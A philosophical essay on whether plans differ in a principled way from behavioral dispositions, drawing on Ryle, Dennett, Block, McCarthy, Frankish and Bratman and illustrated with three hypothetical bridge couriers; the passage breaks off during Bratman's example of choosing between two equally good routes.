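# Whether the Distinction Between Plans and Behavioral Dispositions Is Principled

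## What plans and dispositions are, and what a principled distinction would be

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not the conditions ever arise. A wine glass is brittle even if it spends fifty years in a cupboard, because it would shatter if someone dropped it. A man who always reaches for the same light switch also has a disposition, even while he sleeps. A plan is a state that settles what to do in some present, future or hypothetical situation. A family that has agreed to take the coast road if snow blocks the pass has a plan, even in a winter without snow.

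Philosophers disagree about how plans and dispositions relate. Some hold that having a plan consists in having a certain pattern of dispositions, so someone who knew what a person would do in every circumstance would know all her plans. Others hold that a plan is a distinct state that plays a particular role in reasoning and produces some of those dispositions. The dispute was first about humans and has recently extended to AI systems.

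An intention, which is easy to confuse with a plan or a disposition, is the state of being settled on doing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has taken no step towards it, not even opening the book. The American philosopher Michael Bratman holds that an intention is an element of a larger plan. That plan is only partial, since the reviewer still has to decide when to read the book and what to say.

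In computing, a policy is a mapping from states to actions (Rose-Hulman teaching slides, 2020), meaning a rule that assigns an action to each situation. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 18 degrees and off otherwise follows a policy in this sense. (A person's "policy" of never lending money to friends is a general intention, which is different.) Under this definition, the action can come from a lookup table or from a long search through possible futures, so we can know that a machine has a policy without knowing whether it has a plan.

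These definitions do not settle the dispute, because Bratman's account of intentions, which are supposed to contrast with dispositions, itself includes a disposition to retain them without reconsidering.

### Ryle's account

Gilbert Ryle gave the dispositional view its classic statement in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He attacked a picture of the mind, which he traced to Descartes, in which verbs such as "knowing", "hoping" and "intending" name episodes in a private stream of consciousness that only its owner can observe. Ryle argued that if this were so, no one could ever be sure that a remark about someone else's mind had any truth in it, yet people routinely make such remarks and correct them when they are wrong. He diagnosed a category mistake, like that of a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the University is. The visitor expects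 another building, but the University is the way in which everything he has seen is organized.

Ryle replaced the hidden episodes with dispositions. According to *The Concept of Mind*, to have a dispositional property is to be bound or liable to enter some state, or undergo some change, when a condition obtains, rather than to be in a particular state already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* explains the consequence with his phrase "inference ticket". "John knows French" licenses us to infer that John follows what he reads in *Le Monde*, but does not report a hidden fact about him. The licence has limits, because we would still say that John knows French if he failed to respond in it when he was asleep, drunk or in a panic.

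Some dispositions, such as pipe smoking, produce nearly the same behavior every time. Ryle called these "single-track" and thought philosophers had gone wrong by taking them as the model for all the others. Most of the dispositions that interest us in people are exercised in ways he called "indefinitely heterogeneous". To convey Elizabeth Bennet's pride, Jane Austen had to show her acting, talking and feeling in a great many situations. Belief also shows in varied behavior. A skater who swears the ice will bear his weight, but keeps to the edge and calls his children away from the middle, has doubts. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, extends this treatment to every attitude, including the intention to move to Hawaii. No single behavior is characteristic of that intention, and someone who has it may price flats, let a lease run out and wince at a rise in air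 fares.

There are also different kinds of dispositions. A capacity is something a person or thing can do, while a tendency is something they are likely to do. Saying that Fido tends to howl at the moon implies that he probably will, whereas saying that he can howl implies only that he might. A liability is a susceptibility to going wrong. Anyone who can spell can also misspell, but misspelling is a liability rather than a second skill. Schwitzgebel adopts this classification and adds the example of a person who tends to make arithmetic mistakes when listening to music, which it would be odd to count among her capacities. Plans don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Someone who can cross a bridge need not plan to, and someone liable to wander across it when drunk certainly does not plan to. A plan looks most like a tendency, but a habit does too.

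*The Concept of Mind* distinguishes habit from intelligent practice. In pure habit, each performance replicates the one before, and the agent may be unable to say a moment later what he did. In intelligent practice, earlier performances modify later ones. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, for example, tests his footing and keeps what works, so he teaches himself how to cross as he goes. Ryle attributes habits to drill and skills to training, yet he counts both as dispositions. He treats motives the same way. For him, asking whether a man acted from force of habit or from kindness is asking which of two dispositions explains the action.

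He comes closest to discussing plans in a list of "higher level tendencies", which includes the resolutions and policies an agent imposes on himself (general intentions) along with addictions, ambitions and loyalties. He writes that these are all behavior tendencies, but of very different kinds. He does not explain there what sets the self-imposed ones apart, and much of the later dispute is about that question.

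### Three couriers

Three couriers cross the same bridge every Friday at noon. The habit courier crosses because he always has, and no longer thinks about it. The bread courier has decided to cross to collect bread from a bakery on the far side. The table courier carries a table of every response the bread courier would ever give, looks up the entry and acts on it. For a year nothing disturbs the routine, and an observer records 52 identical crossings for each man. After that year, one of three things happens.

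| | The bridge closes | The bakery shuts | A clashing errand comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit courier | Walks to the barrier, stops, goes home | Crosses at noon as before | Heads for the bridge at noon and misses the errand |
| Bread courier | Takes the ferry | Stops crossing and looks for another bakery | Collects the bread at ten and runs the errand at noon |
| Table courier | Takes the ferry | Stops crossing and looks for another bakery | Collects the bread at ten and runs the errand at noon |

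The habit courier and the bread courier had different dispositions all year, even before anything went wrong, just as the glass in the cupboard differs from a steel cup. Ryle's example of the marksman shows how to detect such a difference. A single bull's eye may be luck, so we watch what he does when the wind strengthens or the target moves. Similarly, we can watch what each courier does when the bridge is closed.

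The habit courier's row is a caricature. A real commuter who finds his usual road closed will generally get home by another, but he does so because he wants to get home, so he is no longer acting from habit alone.

The bread courier's row raises a difficulty. He takes the ferry only if he believes that it is running and minds the fare less than he minds going without bread. What a desire disposes someone to do depends on his other mental states, so nobody can spell out the behavior that belongs to one mental state without mentioning others. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), credits this point to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, and it holds for plans too. A defender of dispositions can answer that the pattern belongs to all of a person's attitudes together. I see nothing incoherent in that answer, but anyone who accepts it must give up on defining "plan" in terms of bare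 movements. Schwitzgebel never hoped to define it that way, since he counts dispositions to enter other mental states as part of the pattern.

The table courier needs a very large table because the bread courier learns from what happens to him. Each entry has to cover the whole history of Fridays so far, not only today's circumstances. With ten distinguishable situations each Friday, one year allows 10<sup>52</sup> histories, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Nobody could build such a table, but the question is what would follow if somebody did.

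Block, an American philosopher, held that two systems could match in all their actual and potential behavior and yet differ in their inner processing in a way that makes one fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. To a first approximation, he specifies a disposition as a set of conditionals, perhaps infinitely many, of the form "if this input, then that output." By this measure the bread courier and the table courier share every disposition, because the table is such a set of conditionals in written form. Block claims only that some ways of producing the behavior do not count as intelligent, not that every intelligent system must be built like us. If Martians behaved as we do but ran on different psychological mechanisms, he writes, it would be crude chauvinism to deny them intelligence.

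Hanoch Ben-Yami's reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), grants that Block's imagined question-answering machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behavior, not its inner processes. If the same applies to the couriers, something is wrong with the table courier's behavior itself, perhaps that he only gives responses someone else chose for him in advance. But it may not apply, because Block and Ben-Yami are arguing about intelligence, and a person could think that the table courier lacks intelligence while being unsure whether he lacks a plan.

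Suppose that the bread courier, waiting for the ferry, pictures the loaf and feels annoyed, and that the table courier does neither. Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to think and feel equally with outward behavior, so on his account the two men have different dispositions. The table courier is therefore a problem mainly for accounts that count only outward responses. To make him a problem for Schwitzgebel, one has to add that the table somehow also produces the picture and the annoyance, and then the two men differ only in how those thoughts come about.

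### What "principled" can mean

The question of whether the distinction between plans and dispositions is principled may mean any of three things, and the answer in the couriers' case depends on which is meant.

She may be asking about a *difference of state*, that is, whether a plan is an inner state over and above any pattern of dispositions. If it is, the bread courier can have a plan that the table courier lacks, even if the two would act alike whenever a bridge was closed or a bakery shut. The usual modern version of this view is representationalism, which holds that having an attitude requires an inner representation that plays the right causal role. Ryle's attack on ghostly episodes does not apply to representationalism, because a representation in the brain is physical and researchers might find it in a laboratory.

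A *difference of pattern* is more modest. It requires planning and habit to be objectively different patterns of dispositions, but it requires no further inner state. The bread courier and the table courier both plan and the habit courier does not, and this would be true even if nobody had ever described them.

The weakest sense is a *difference of description*, where only the describer's purposes separate a plan from any other disposition. An engineer who is estimating wear on the bridge can treat the three couriers as three equal loads. The baker cares who will turn up when the bridge closes, and so he has a use for the word "plan". Mixed cases make this reading tempting. Take a courier who would catch the ferry when the bridge closed but would go on crossing after the bakery shut. Does he plan? It is natural to shrug and to say that it depends on why one is asking. But a blurred boundary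 does not show that there are no objective differences on either side of it, and Ryle has the right comparison: nobody can say exactly where the suburb ends and the country begins. (Where to place Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent, is itself in dispute.)

One can hold that plans and dispositions are different patterns of behavior but not different inner states. Ryle took this view of habit and motive, which he considered different dispositions, neither of them an inner event. One objection is that something inside the bread courier must explain why he takes the ferry while the habit courier goes home. Ryle replied that finding such hidden processes would only entitle us to predictions that we already make and know we are entitled to make. I think this underrates the discovery, because someone who knows why glass is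 brittle can predict how a new kind of glass will behave before anyone has dropped any.

The position does not depend on that response. One can grant that some mechanism explains the pattern and still deny that having the plan *consists* in having the mechanism. Glass and biscuits, for example, are both brittle, but for different physical reasons. Schwitzgebel calls an account "superficial" if it identifies a property with a pattern in the surface phenomena, and "deep" if it identifies the property with whatever underlies them. If a perfect duplicate of a cat came together by chance out of scattered matter, it would be a cat on a superficial account, but not on a deep account that requires the right evolutionary history. Both accounts are compatible with the fact that ordinary cats have ancestors. In the same way, both sides can accept that the bread courier's brain explains his detours and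 still disagree about whether the table courier plans to fetch bread.

The distinction between plans and dispositions matters beyond the philosophy of action because of planning expressivism, Allan Gibbard's view that judging that something is the thing to do means being in a planning state, not describing a fact. If Gibbard is right, normative judgments (judgments about what ought to be done, or what there is reason to do) are plans, and anything without plans makes no such judgments, however fluently it talks about what one ought to do. Suppose all three couriers say that crossing is the thing to do. If planning takes a special inner state, the table courier may be making no judgment, though he would defend his remark against every objection exactly as the bread courier would. If planning is a pattern, he judges as the bread courier does, and the habit courier may be the one making no judgment.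 If the difference lies only in the description, whether any of them has made a normative judgment depends partly on who is asking and why.

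## Dennett's intentional stance, 1971 to 1991

Ryle treated a remark about someone's mind as a licence to predict what that person will do. His student, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, wanted to know which things can be predicted this way and what makes the predictions reliable. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) starts with a chess-playing computer and three ways its opponent might try to predict its next move.

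From the *physical stance*, the opponent applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits to the printed reply. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables for anyone to do it, and in practice people save the physical stance for breakdowns ("it isn't plugged in"). From the *design stance*, she ignores the machine's materials and assumes that it will work as designed. If she has a copy of the program, she can work out its reply by following the instructions by hand. The *intentional stance* adds the assumption that the design is good, so that the machine will make the most rational move open to it, given its goals and information. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in any other way.

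Suppose that the opponent has left a knight where the program could take it, but that taking it would cost the program a rook a few moves later. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the steps by which she can predict the reply:

1. She decides to treat the program as a rational agent.
2. She works out which beliefs it ought to have in its situation. It ought to know where the pieces stand, how they move and what would happen to its rook.
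3. She works out which desires it ought to have. It ought to want checkmate and, on the way there, to keep its stronger pieces.
4. She works out what an agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and predicts that the program will leave the knight alone.

The prediction can fail. If the program looks only two moves ahead, it will miss the danger to its rook, and an opponent who learns this will attribute less foresight to it next time. The steps also don't always single out one move, but they usually narrow a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

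None of the four steps mentions a plan. In 1971 Dennett listed intentions among the states we ascribe, along with hopes, fears and hunches, but the steps derive the move directly from beliefs and desires. If the program has been massing its pieces on the king's side, the opponent will expect an attack, but only because an attack is now the best use of those pieces. A program committed to the attack would continue it even when something else looked slightly better on a fresh assessment of the board. Under the four steps as they stand, this would be a lapse from rationality.

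### Whether the pattern is really there

In 1971 Dennett seemed to treat ascribing beliefs and desires as merely convenient. He held that whether a thing counts as an intentional system depends on how somebody explains and predicts its behavior, and his definition does not imply that such systems really have beliefs and desires. Ten years later he admitted that he had sometimes invited a subjective reading, and he tried to discourage it. He now wrote that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but that one can discern it only from the intentional stance and confirm it only by seeing how well the stance predicts behavior. On this view, to believe that the bakery is open is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that a system has an attitude if and only if the best interpretation of its behavior ascribes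 it.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection that Dennett used to support his own view. Suppose Martians arrive who understand us as well as clever engineers understand a thermostat. They can predict everything that happens on Wall Street from the motions of particles, so they never need to credit anyone with a belief. This suggests that we might be believers only to less intelligent observers. Dennett answers that when a broker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can foresee the exact movements of his fingers as he dials. But they miss a real pattern unless they also see that countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market.

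*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of *True Believers* for readers interested in AI safety, takes the Martians to show that having intentions depends partly on the observer's powers of prediction, although it grants that the patterns are objective. Dennett draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Anyone can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is a fact about the thing observed. A Martian could still reply that he can calculate all those other finger movements too, and that grouping them as "ordering shares" is a human habit, not a fact he has missed.

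In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) offers a test that bears on this reply. A picture made of 900 black or white dots can always be sent as a bit map, which lists the color of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits. No shorter description will reproduce the picture if the dots are random. If a shorter one would, the picture contains a real pattern, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. So the Martian's complaint about human habits has no bearing on whether a pattern is real, because how far data can be compressed does not depend on who is looking at it.

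Dennett's example is a picture of vertical black bars, ten dots wide and ten dots apart, to which he adds varying amounts of noise. We can allow 50 bits for describing the bars and use the rest of the message to identify the dots that are the wrong color. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes 10 bits, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, so nine wrong dots take 90 bits and the whole message takes 140. As the number of wrong dots grows, it soon takes fewer bits to state how many there are, which takes another 10 bits, and then give a serial number from a list of all the possible sets of that many dots. With *N* such sets, the serial number takes about log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits.

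| Wrong dots | Bars, with each wrong dot named | Bars, with a serial number for the set | Bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 140 bits | about 130 bits | 900 bits |
| 225 (25%) | 2,300 bits | about 785 bits | 900 bits |
| 450 (50%) | 4,550 bits | about 955 bits | 900 bits |

Mentioning the bars still shortens the message when a quarter of the dots are wrong, but when half are wrong it makes the message longer than the bit map, so there is no longer a pattern.

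Dennett connects patterns of dots to minds through the Game of Life, a grid invented by the mathematician John Conway in which each square is either on or off. One rule determines the next moment. A square with exactly two neighbors on stays as it is, a square with exactly three is on, and every other square is off. In principle, such squares can form a general-purpose computer, which could run a chess program. A self-copying version would need about 10<sup>13</sup> squares, which at a millimeter each would fill a screen three kilometers across. Someone who knew only the rule would have to apply it to trillions of squares, over hundreds of thousands of moments, to find out what happens next. Someone who guessed that the computer was playing chess could work out White's best move in her head. Her prediction could be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck it, but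 she saves an enormous amount of work.

The three couriers are a somewhat difficult case for the test because the year's record of 52 noon crossings compresses to the same single line for each of them. Dennett calls each picture a window on "an indefinitely larger world of further data", which for the couriers has to include hypothetical Fridays when the bridge closes or the bakery shuts. Once those Fridays are included, "he wants bread and knows where to get it" summarizes an enormous number of the bread courier's responses and hardly any of the habit courier's. This is a difference in the pattern of their responses, and it doesn't depend on the baker's interest in who turns up.

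### Fictions, patterns and ties

People who say that it is "a matter of interpretation" whether someone has a plan may mean different things. They may mean that plans are a useful fiction and that, strictly speaking, nobody has one. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a 1987 passage in which Dennett sketches an emerging consensus that beliefs and desires do not strictly exist, but that we can hardly do without the words. Readers understandably took him for a fictionalist. In 1991, though, Dennett distinguished his "mild realism" from the view of the American philosopher Richard Rorty, for whom the pattern lies only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett points out that astrology also has an elaborate vocabulary and loyal users, but that nobody has got rich by betting on its patterns, only by selling them to others, whereas people can make money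 by betting on what others believe and want.

Or they may mean that a plan is an objective pattern that one can pick out only by interpreting. Dennett accepts this. He denies that the brain must contain a structure matching the pattern, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor held it must, although in 1981 he expected some version of Fodor's hypothesis to prove correct. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe took a similar view of Aristotle's account of practical reasoning. She thought it would generally be absurd to read the account as a description of what goes through people's heads, and wrote that it describes an order "which is there whenever actions are done with intentions". The bread courier's actions on Friday have such an order even if he never runs through it in his head. He goes to the bakery to get bread, and to reach the bakery he takes the bridge, or the ferry if the bridge is closed.

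Dennett also accepts the more unsettling claim that two interpretations may be equally good. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts largely agree, but Brown's implies that she will decide to kill herself and Jones's implies that she will not. If she does kill herself, Jones can attribute his failed prediction to noise, just as Brown did when Ella ordered the steak and not the lobster. If both schemes predict well over the long run, and their failures follow no pattern that would let either man improve, then no deeper fact makes one of them the true account of her mind. Dennett writes that the choice between them would be "up to the observer".

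The American philosopher Donald Davidson had compared such rival schemes to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for one temperature. Dennett rejects the comparison because switching between Fahrenheit and Celsius never changes a weather forecast, whereas Brown and Jones disagree about whether Ella will live. He grants that a close look at her brain in the last moments would have favored Brown's prediction. But anyone who looks that closely has moved from the intentional stance to the physical or design stance, and is using details that both men had agreed to treat as noise.

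Plans can produce the same kind of tie. One example is the mixed case, the courier who would catch the ferry but would keep crossing after the bakery shut. Brown says that he plans to fetch bread and is absent-minded. Jones says that he has a habit of getting to the far bank and a passing taste for bread. Of 100 eventful Fridays, each man predicts 90 correctly, but they miss different ones. If neither can do better, Dennett must say that there is no further fact about whether this courier has a plan, so in this case the distinction is only a difference of description. This concession applies only to ties. It doesn't cover the bread courier, because anyone who interprets him as a creature of habit will predict wrongly every time the bridge closes.

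### Room for intention

In *Inquiry* (1984), the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of dispositions to act. Someone desires that P if she tends to act in ways that would make P true if her beliefs were true. She believes that P if she tends to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if P and her other beliefs were true. Each definition relies on the other, so an interpreter has to assign beliefs and desires together. A man walking to the bridge may want bread and believe that the bakery is across the river, or he may want exercise and believe that walking will provide it. Only further behavior narrows the choice. Dennett had remarked in 1971 that this circularity was not accidental.

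Stalnaker's pair of definitions does not cover intention. The obvious definition to add, that an intention is whichever desire wins, fails because a person can form an intention without any change in his desires. Suppose two bakeries, one to the east and one to the west, are equally far away and sell the same loaf at the same price. On Thursday a courier settles on the east one. He is now disposed to go east, and under Stalnaker's definitions this can only mean that he has come to want the east bakery more. Yet he would not pay a penny to keep the east bakery open rather than the west. He likes the two shops as he did on Wednesday and has only stopped deliberating about which to visit.

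A better proposal adds more dispositions. Someone intends that P if she tends to act so as to make P true and also tends to look for means to P, rule out options that would prevent P, and avoid reconsidering unless something relevant changes. This description fits the courier who has settled on the east bakery but not the one who merely likes it. A dispositional theory can therefore account for intention, but only if it includes dispositions to think as well as to act, as Schwitzgebel's does. Those dispositions to think do not follow from Stalnaker's two definitions. A defender of the original pair could try to derive them from a desire not to waste time on reconsidering. But everyone who ever settles anything would need that desire, including people who enjoy reconsidering, and it begins to look like intention itself.

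### Thermostats

If predictive success is enough for a system to have attitudes such as belief, very simple machines may have some. The computer scientist John McCarthy welcomed this conclusion. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argues that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary for expressing what one knows about its state. Such ascriptions are useful when they help someone understand, predict or repair the machine. They are most straightforward for a thermostat, whose workings we know, and most useful for systems whose workings we hardly know. McCarthy allowed the thermostat three beliefs: that the room is too hot, too cold, or all right. He conceded that nobody needs the concept of belief to understand a thermostat, but later argued that leaving out the easy cases for that reason would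 be like starting the number system at two because one can manage without zero.

The American philosopher John Searle thought McCarthy's claim ridiculous. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, he calls it his favorite in "the literature of exaggerated claims on behalf of the digital computer". His serious objection is that if a thermostat has beliefs, then attitudes are too easy to attribute, and we learn almost nothing about a thing by hearing that it has them.

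Dennett agrees that there must be some limit to what counts as having beliefs. Interpreting a lectern as believing that it stands at the center of the civilized world, and wanting above all to stay there, adds no predictive power, because we already knew that it would stay put and made up the beliefs to fit. A thermostat does slightly better, but the same device, connected differently, could control the water in a tank, and its "belief" about heat would become a "belief" about water. Dennett then imagines a thermostat that can also see people shivering, be told that the room is cold, and use geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold too. It can even choose its fuel and buy from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device is suited to fewer other jobs without modification, until in practice only one interpretation fits, and Dennett says that it has beliefs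 about heat and about this very room. He finds no single point between the thermostat and us at which belief begins.

This explains how a machine could acquire richer beliefs better than it explains how one could acquire a plan. The enriched thermostat might begin to look like a planner if it ordered fuel in October for the coldest weeks of January, then turned down a cheaper offer in November because its tank would have no room. The ordinary thermostat settles nothing in advance. Dennett's compression test is another reason not to attribute a plan to it, since "it intends to keep the room at 18 degrees" is no shorter than "on below 18 degrees, otherwise off". Describing the bread courier's Fridays without mentioning intentions, however, would take many volumes of rules.

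### Block's stored table

An interpretationist like Dennett judges a system by its actual and possible behavior. For this reason, Brian McLaughlin and John O'Leary-Hawthorne titled their critique of him "Dennett's Logical Behaviorism". Dennett answers them in *Get Real*. The table courier is a hard case for any such view. The example is based on a machine that Block described in 1981, the year *True Believers* was published, though McCarthy had mentioned the idea in passing in 1956.

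Block begins with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He wants to refute the strongest version of the idea behind the test, which he takes to be that conversational intelligence is the *capacity* to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. Someone who is paralyzed, or who sees an advantage in playing dumb, may lack the disposition to reply sensibly but still has the capacity.

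People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a large and clever team that lists every one in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking at each point what his Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the judge answers, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. The machine would never say anything foolish, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He extends the argument to robots that move around. Senses, too, could deliver a finite number of distinguishable inputs in a finite time, he argues, so a robot could carry a table for every situation it might meet. The table courier is such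 a robot with a small delivery round.

Block rejects the objection that, by his reasoning, any intelligent machine has only its programmers' intelligence. A machine built to learn and solve problems would be using its own intelligence, as we use ours although we owe it largely to our parents' efforts. In the table machine, by contrast, a programmer thought of the joke that the judge laughs at. Block also rejects the objection that he has changed the meaning of "intelligent". His example is Jones, who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, a method he found in a comic book. Everyone who hears how Jones does it stops admiring his chess, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already takes in how a performance is produced.

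Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behavior, not its processing, and compares the machine to a suitor who recites love poetry that a friend whispers to him. The comparison is apt, but it helps an interpretationist less than it seems to. The woman hears the poetry but not the whispering, and the judge likewise can't tell from the replies that someone chose them in advance. If being told what to say counts as part of the machine's behavior, then "behavior" includes the history of that behavior.

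Block's table would be far bigger than the courier's, which was already too big to build. If the judge has 20 turns in the hour and chooses each time from only 10,000 possible remarks, the team must prepare for 10,000<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>80</sup>, different sequences. Block's argument still holds, because he is attacking a definition, which must cover merely possible machines too. But the table's size limits what his argument shows about actual machines. Dennett observes that small additions to what a system can handle tend to multiply its internal complexity, and he infers that the brain, which is finite, compact and fast, must use some economical principles of representation. By the same reasoning, anything we ever meet that responds as flexibly as the bread courier will not be using a table. Its behavior is then excellent evidence about its inner workings, although behavior that is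 evidence for an inner plan is not itself the plan.

The table courier's table is in effect a bit map of the bread courier's dispositions, with every response written out in full, and "he plans to fetch bread" compresses it as well as it compresses the original. By the test of *Real Patterns*, the pattern is there. Dennett defines a believer in the fullest sense as anything whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably and voluminously, so he has no easy way to deny the table courier his attitudes. The most plausible way out is to interpret the courier together with whoever compiled his table. Block notes that a two-way radio also produces sensible remarks, but the best interpretation of the whole arrangement assigns them to the person at the other end. Similarly, the table's compiler thought through every closed bridge and shuttered bakery, so the plan is real but may be the compiler's.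 An interpretationist who accepts this can still treat plans as patterns, but must give up the idea that one can tell whose plan it is from the courier's responses alone.

### Making up one's mind

Dennett also drew a distinction within the mind that bears directly on plans. A diner orders a two-egg mushroom omelet, French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Dennett suggests that no creature without language could acquire such a specific desire, and that the diner himself may have wanted nothing so exact before he spoke. But people often have to say what they want in order to get it. Once the diner has ordered, he acquires an interest in getting exactly what he asked for, because he is a man of his word.

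Dennett draws a similar distinction between beliefs and opinions. He uses "opinion" for a state that depends on language, roughly betting that a particular sentence is true. We gain and lose millions of ordinary beliefs as we look around, without deciding to, whereas we make up our minds to hold an opinion. The Greek philosopher Democritus had a sweeping theory of physics, which Dennett supposes for the sake of argument was entirely false. The claims of that theory were Democritus's opinions. He also had countless true beliefs about which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals, and almost all of them would have survived if he had changed his mind about physics.

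The British philosopher Keith Frankish developed the distinction into a theory of two levels in *Mind and Supermind* (2004). The basic level consists of beliefs and desires that come in degrees, that we don't choose, and that an interpreter can ascribe from the pattern of our behavior. The upper level consists of attitudes that a person consciously takes up by adopting a policy, or general intention, of using some sentence as a premise in her reasoning. She sticks to the policy because of her basic-level attitudes, namely a desire to stick to it and a belief that doing so means drawing certain conclusions and avoiding others.

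The same account extends easily to plans. On Thursday the courier tells himself "I'm going to the east bakery at noon tomorrow", and he then reasons from that sentence. When a friend suggests lunch at noon on Friday, he proposes one o'clock. Like the diner, he has acquired an interest in doing what he said, in addition to his interest in bread, and he can have it without preferring the east bakery to the west. The two-level theory thus supplies what belief and desire left out. The difference it restores is one of pattern rather than state, because the commitment consists in further dispositions, such as turning down lunch at noon, that an interpreter can detect by their predictive value. Saying the sentence is not enough. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), similarly treat it as crucial whether a language model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained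 as promoting goals.

If plans are tied to sentences, a courier who would take the ferry, look for another bakery and move his errands around, but who never puts any of this into words, has no plan at the upper level. Yet he does everything that distinguished the bread courier from the habit courier. Frankish must either deny that he plans or accept a simpler kind of planning that needs no words. He may also end up explaining intentions by other intentions, since a person's policy of reasoning from a sentence is itself something she has settled on. Frankish can answer that the policy rests only on basic beliefs and desires. But then the courier keeps to his plan only as long as he wants to, and one can fairly ask whether he has settled anything if his resolve depends on his wanting, from moment to moment, to keep it.

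## Bratman's planning theory and its critics, 1984 to 2026

Frankish's courier keeps to his plan because he wants to. Bratman doubts that desires and beliefs are enough to settle anything. He opposes what he calls the desire-belief model, on which intending to do something is just having certain desires and beliefs that are suitably related.

Donald Davidson gave this model its best-known form in 1963. A woman comes home after dark and flips a switch because she wants to light the room and believes the switch will do it. For Davidson, her action is intentional because this desire and belief cause it in the right way. He later illustrated why "in the right way" matters with a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, knows that loosening his grip would do it, and is so unnerved by the thought that he lets go without choosing to. Luca Ferrero, in a chapter on Davidson's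 account of intention, explains that to say the woman acted "with the intention of lighting the room" is only to say what caused her action, not to name a third mental state.

The model has trouble explaining intentions about the future. Someone who intends to review a book but has not yet opened it has done nothing that a desire and a belief could have caused. By 1978 Davidson had changed his mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he accepted such cases of "pure intending" and saw no reason to deny that the same state is present when the person acts. He now identified an intention with an "all-out" judgment, which evaluates the action as a whole and not only in some respect. Bratman thought that this was still inadequate. Someone who passes two equally attractive bookstores, and has time for only one, can judge all-out that stopping at either would be just as good without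 having decided where to stop.

### What intentions do

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) starts from intentions for the future, where the role of intention is easiest to see, whereas most philosophers of action had started from what people do intentionally. He writes that we are "planning creatures" who decide things in advance so that we can coordinate what we do on Monday with what we do on Thursday, and with what other people do.

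He also points out that the word "plan" is ambiguous. It can mean an abstract structure, perhaps a partial function from circumstances to actions, which two people can share as they might share a recipe. It can also mean the state of *having* a plan, which is the sense Bratman uses. A plan in the abstract sense is close to what computer scientists call a policy, and writing one down does not commit anyone to anything.

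In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman illustrates the commitment involved in intention with a trip to the Tanner library. Even if going to Tanner this afternoon is what he wants most, he might still be wondering whether to take the afternoon off and go to a concert. If he *intends* to go to Tanner, he treats the matter as closed unless something relevant comes up. He starts to think about how to get there, perhaps looking up a bus, and stops considering anything that would keep him away from the library. When the time comes he goes, other things being equal, whereas a desire only influences what he does.

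Bratman attaches norms to these roles. A person's intentions are *weakly consistent* if she could combine them all into one plan that is possible to carry out. They are *strongly consistent* if she could carry out that plan in a world where her beliefs are true. Rationality requires strong consistency, other things being equal, because a plan that cannot succeed in the world as she takes it to be will not coordinate anything. Desires don't have to meet this requirement. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today while knowing that he can't do both, but he would be irrational if he intended to do both. Another norm, *means-end coherence*, requires a person to fill in her plan in time, with at least as much detail as she thinks she needs to carry it out. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of his later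 essays, reports that he takes such requirements to be part of what plans are.

Bratman uses the consistency norm to argue that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. He imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, guiding a missile towards a target in each. He knows that the games are linked so that he can hit either target but not both. He tries for both anyway, since that improves his chances of hitting one, and he hits the first by skill. He surely hits it intentionally. But if he intends to hit it, then by symmetry he also intends to hit the other, and his intentions are inconsistent with what he knows. Since his strategy is not irrational, Bratman concludes that he has neither intention, though he does intend something else. So a person can steer skilfully towards a goal, correcting his aim as he goes, without the goal being part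 of his plan.

### Settling a tie

Bratman's best example against the desire-belief model is a choice between two routes to San Francisco, Route 101 and Route 280, that he finds equally good. Suppose both take 50 minutes and a driver settles on 101 at breakfast.

By the time she reaches the junction, she may have ordinary reasons to prefer 101, such as a promise to return a book to a friend who lives beside it. Plans usually grow this way, and a desire-belief theorist can easily explain it. But suppose she has arranged nothing else and, like the courier who settled on the east bakery, still has no preference. At the junction she takes 101 without asking herself which road to take.

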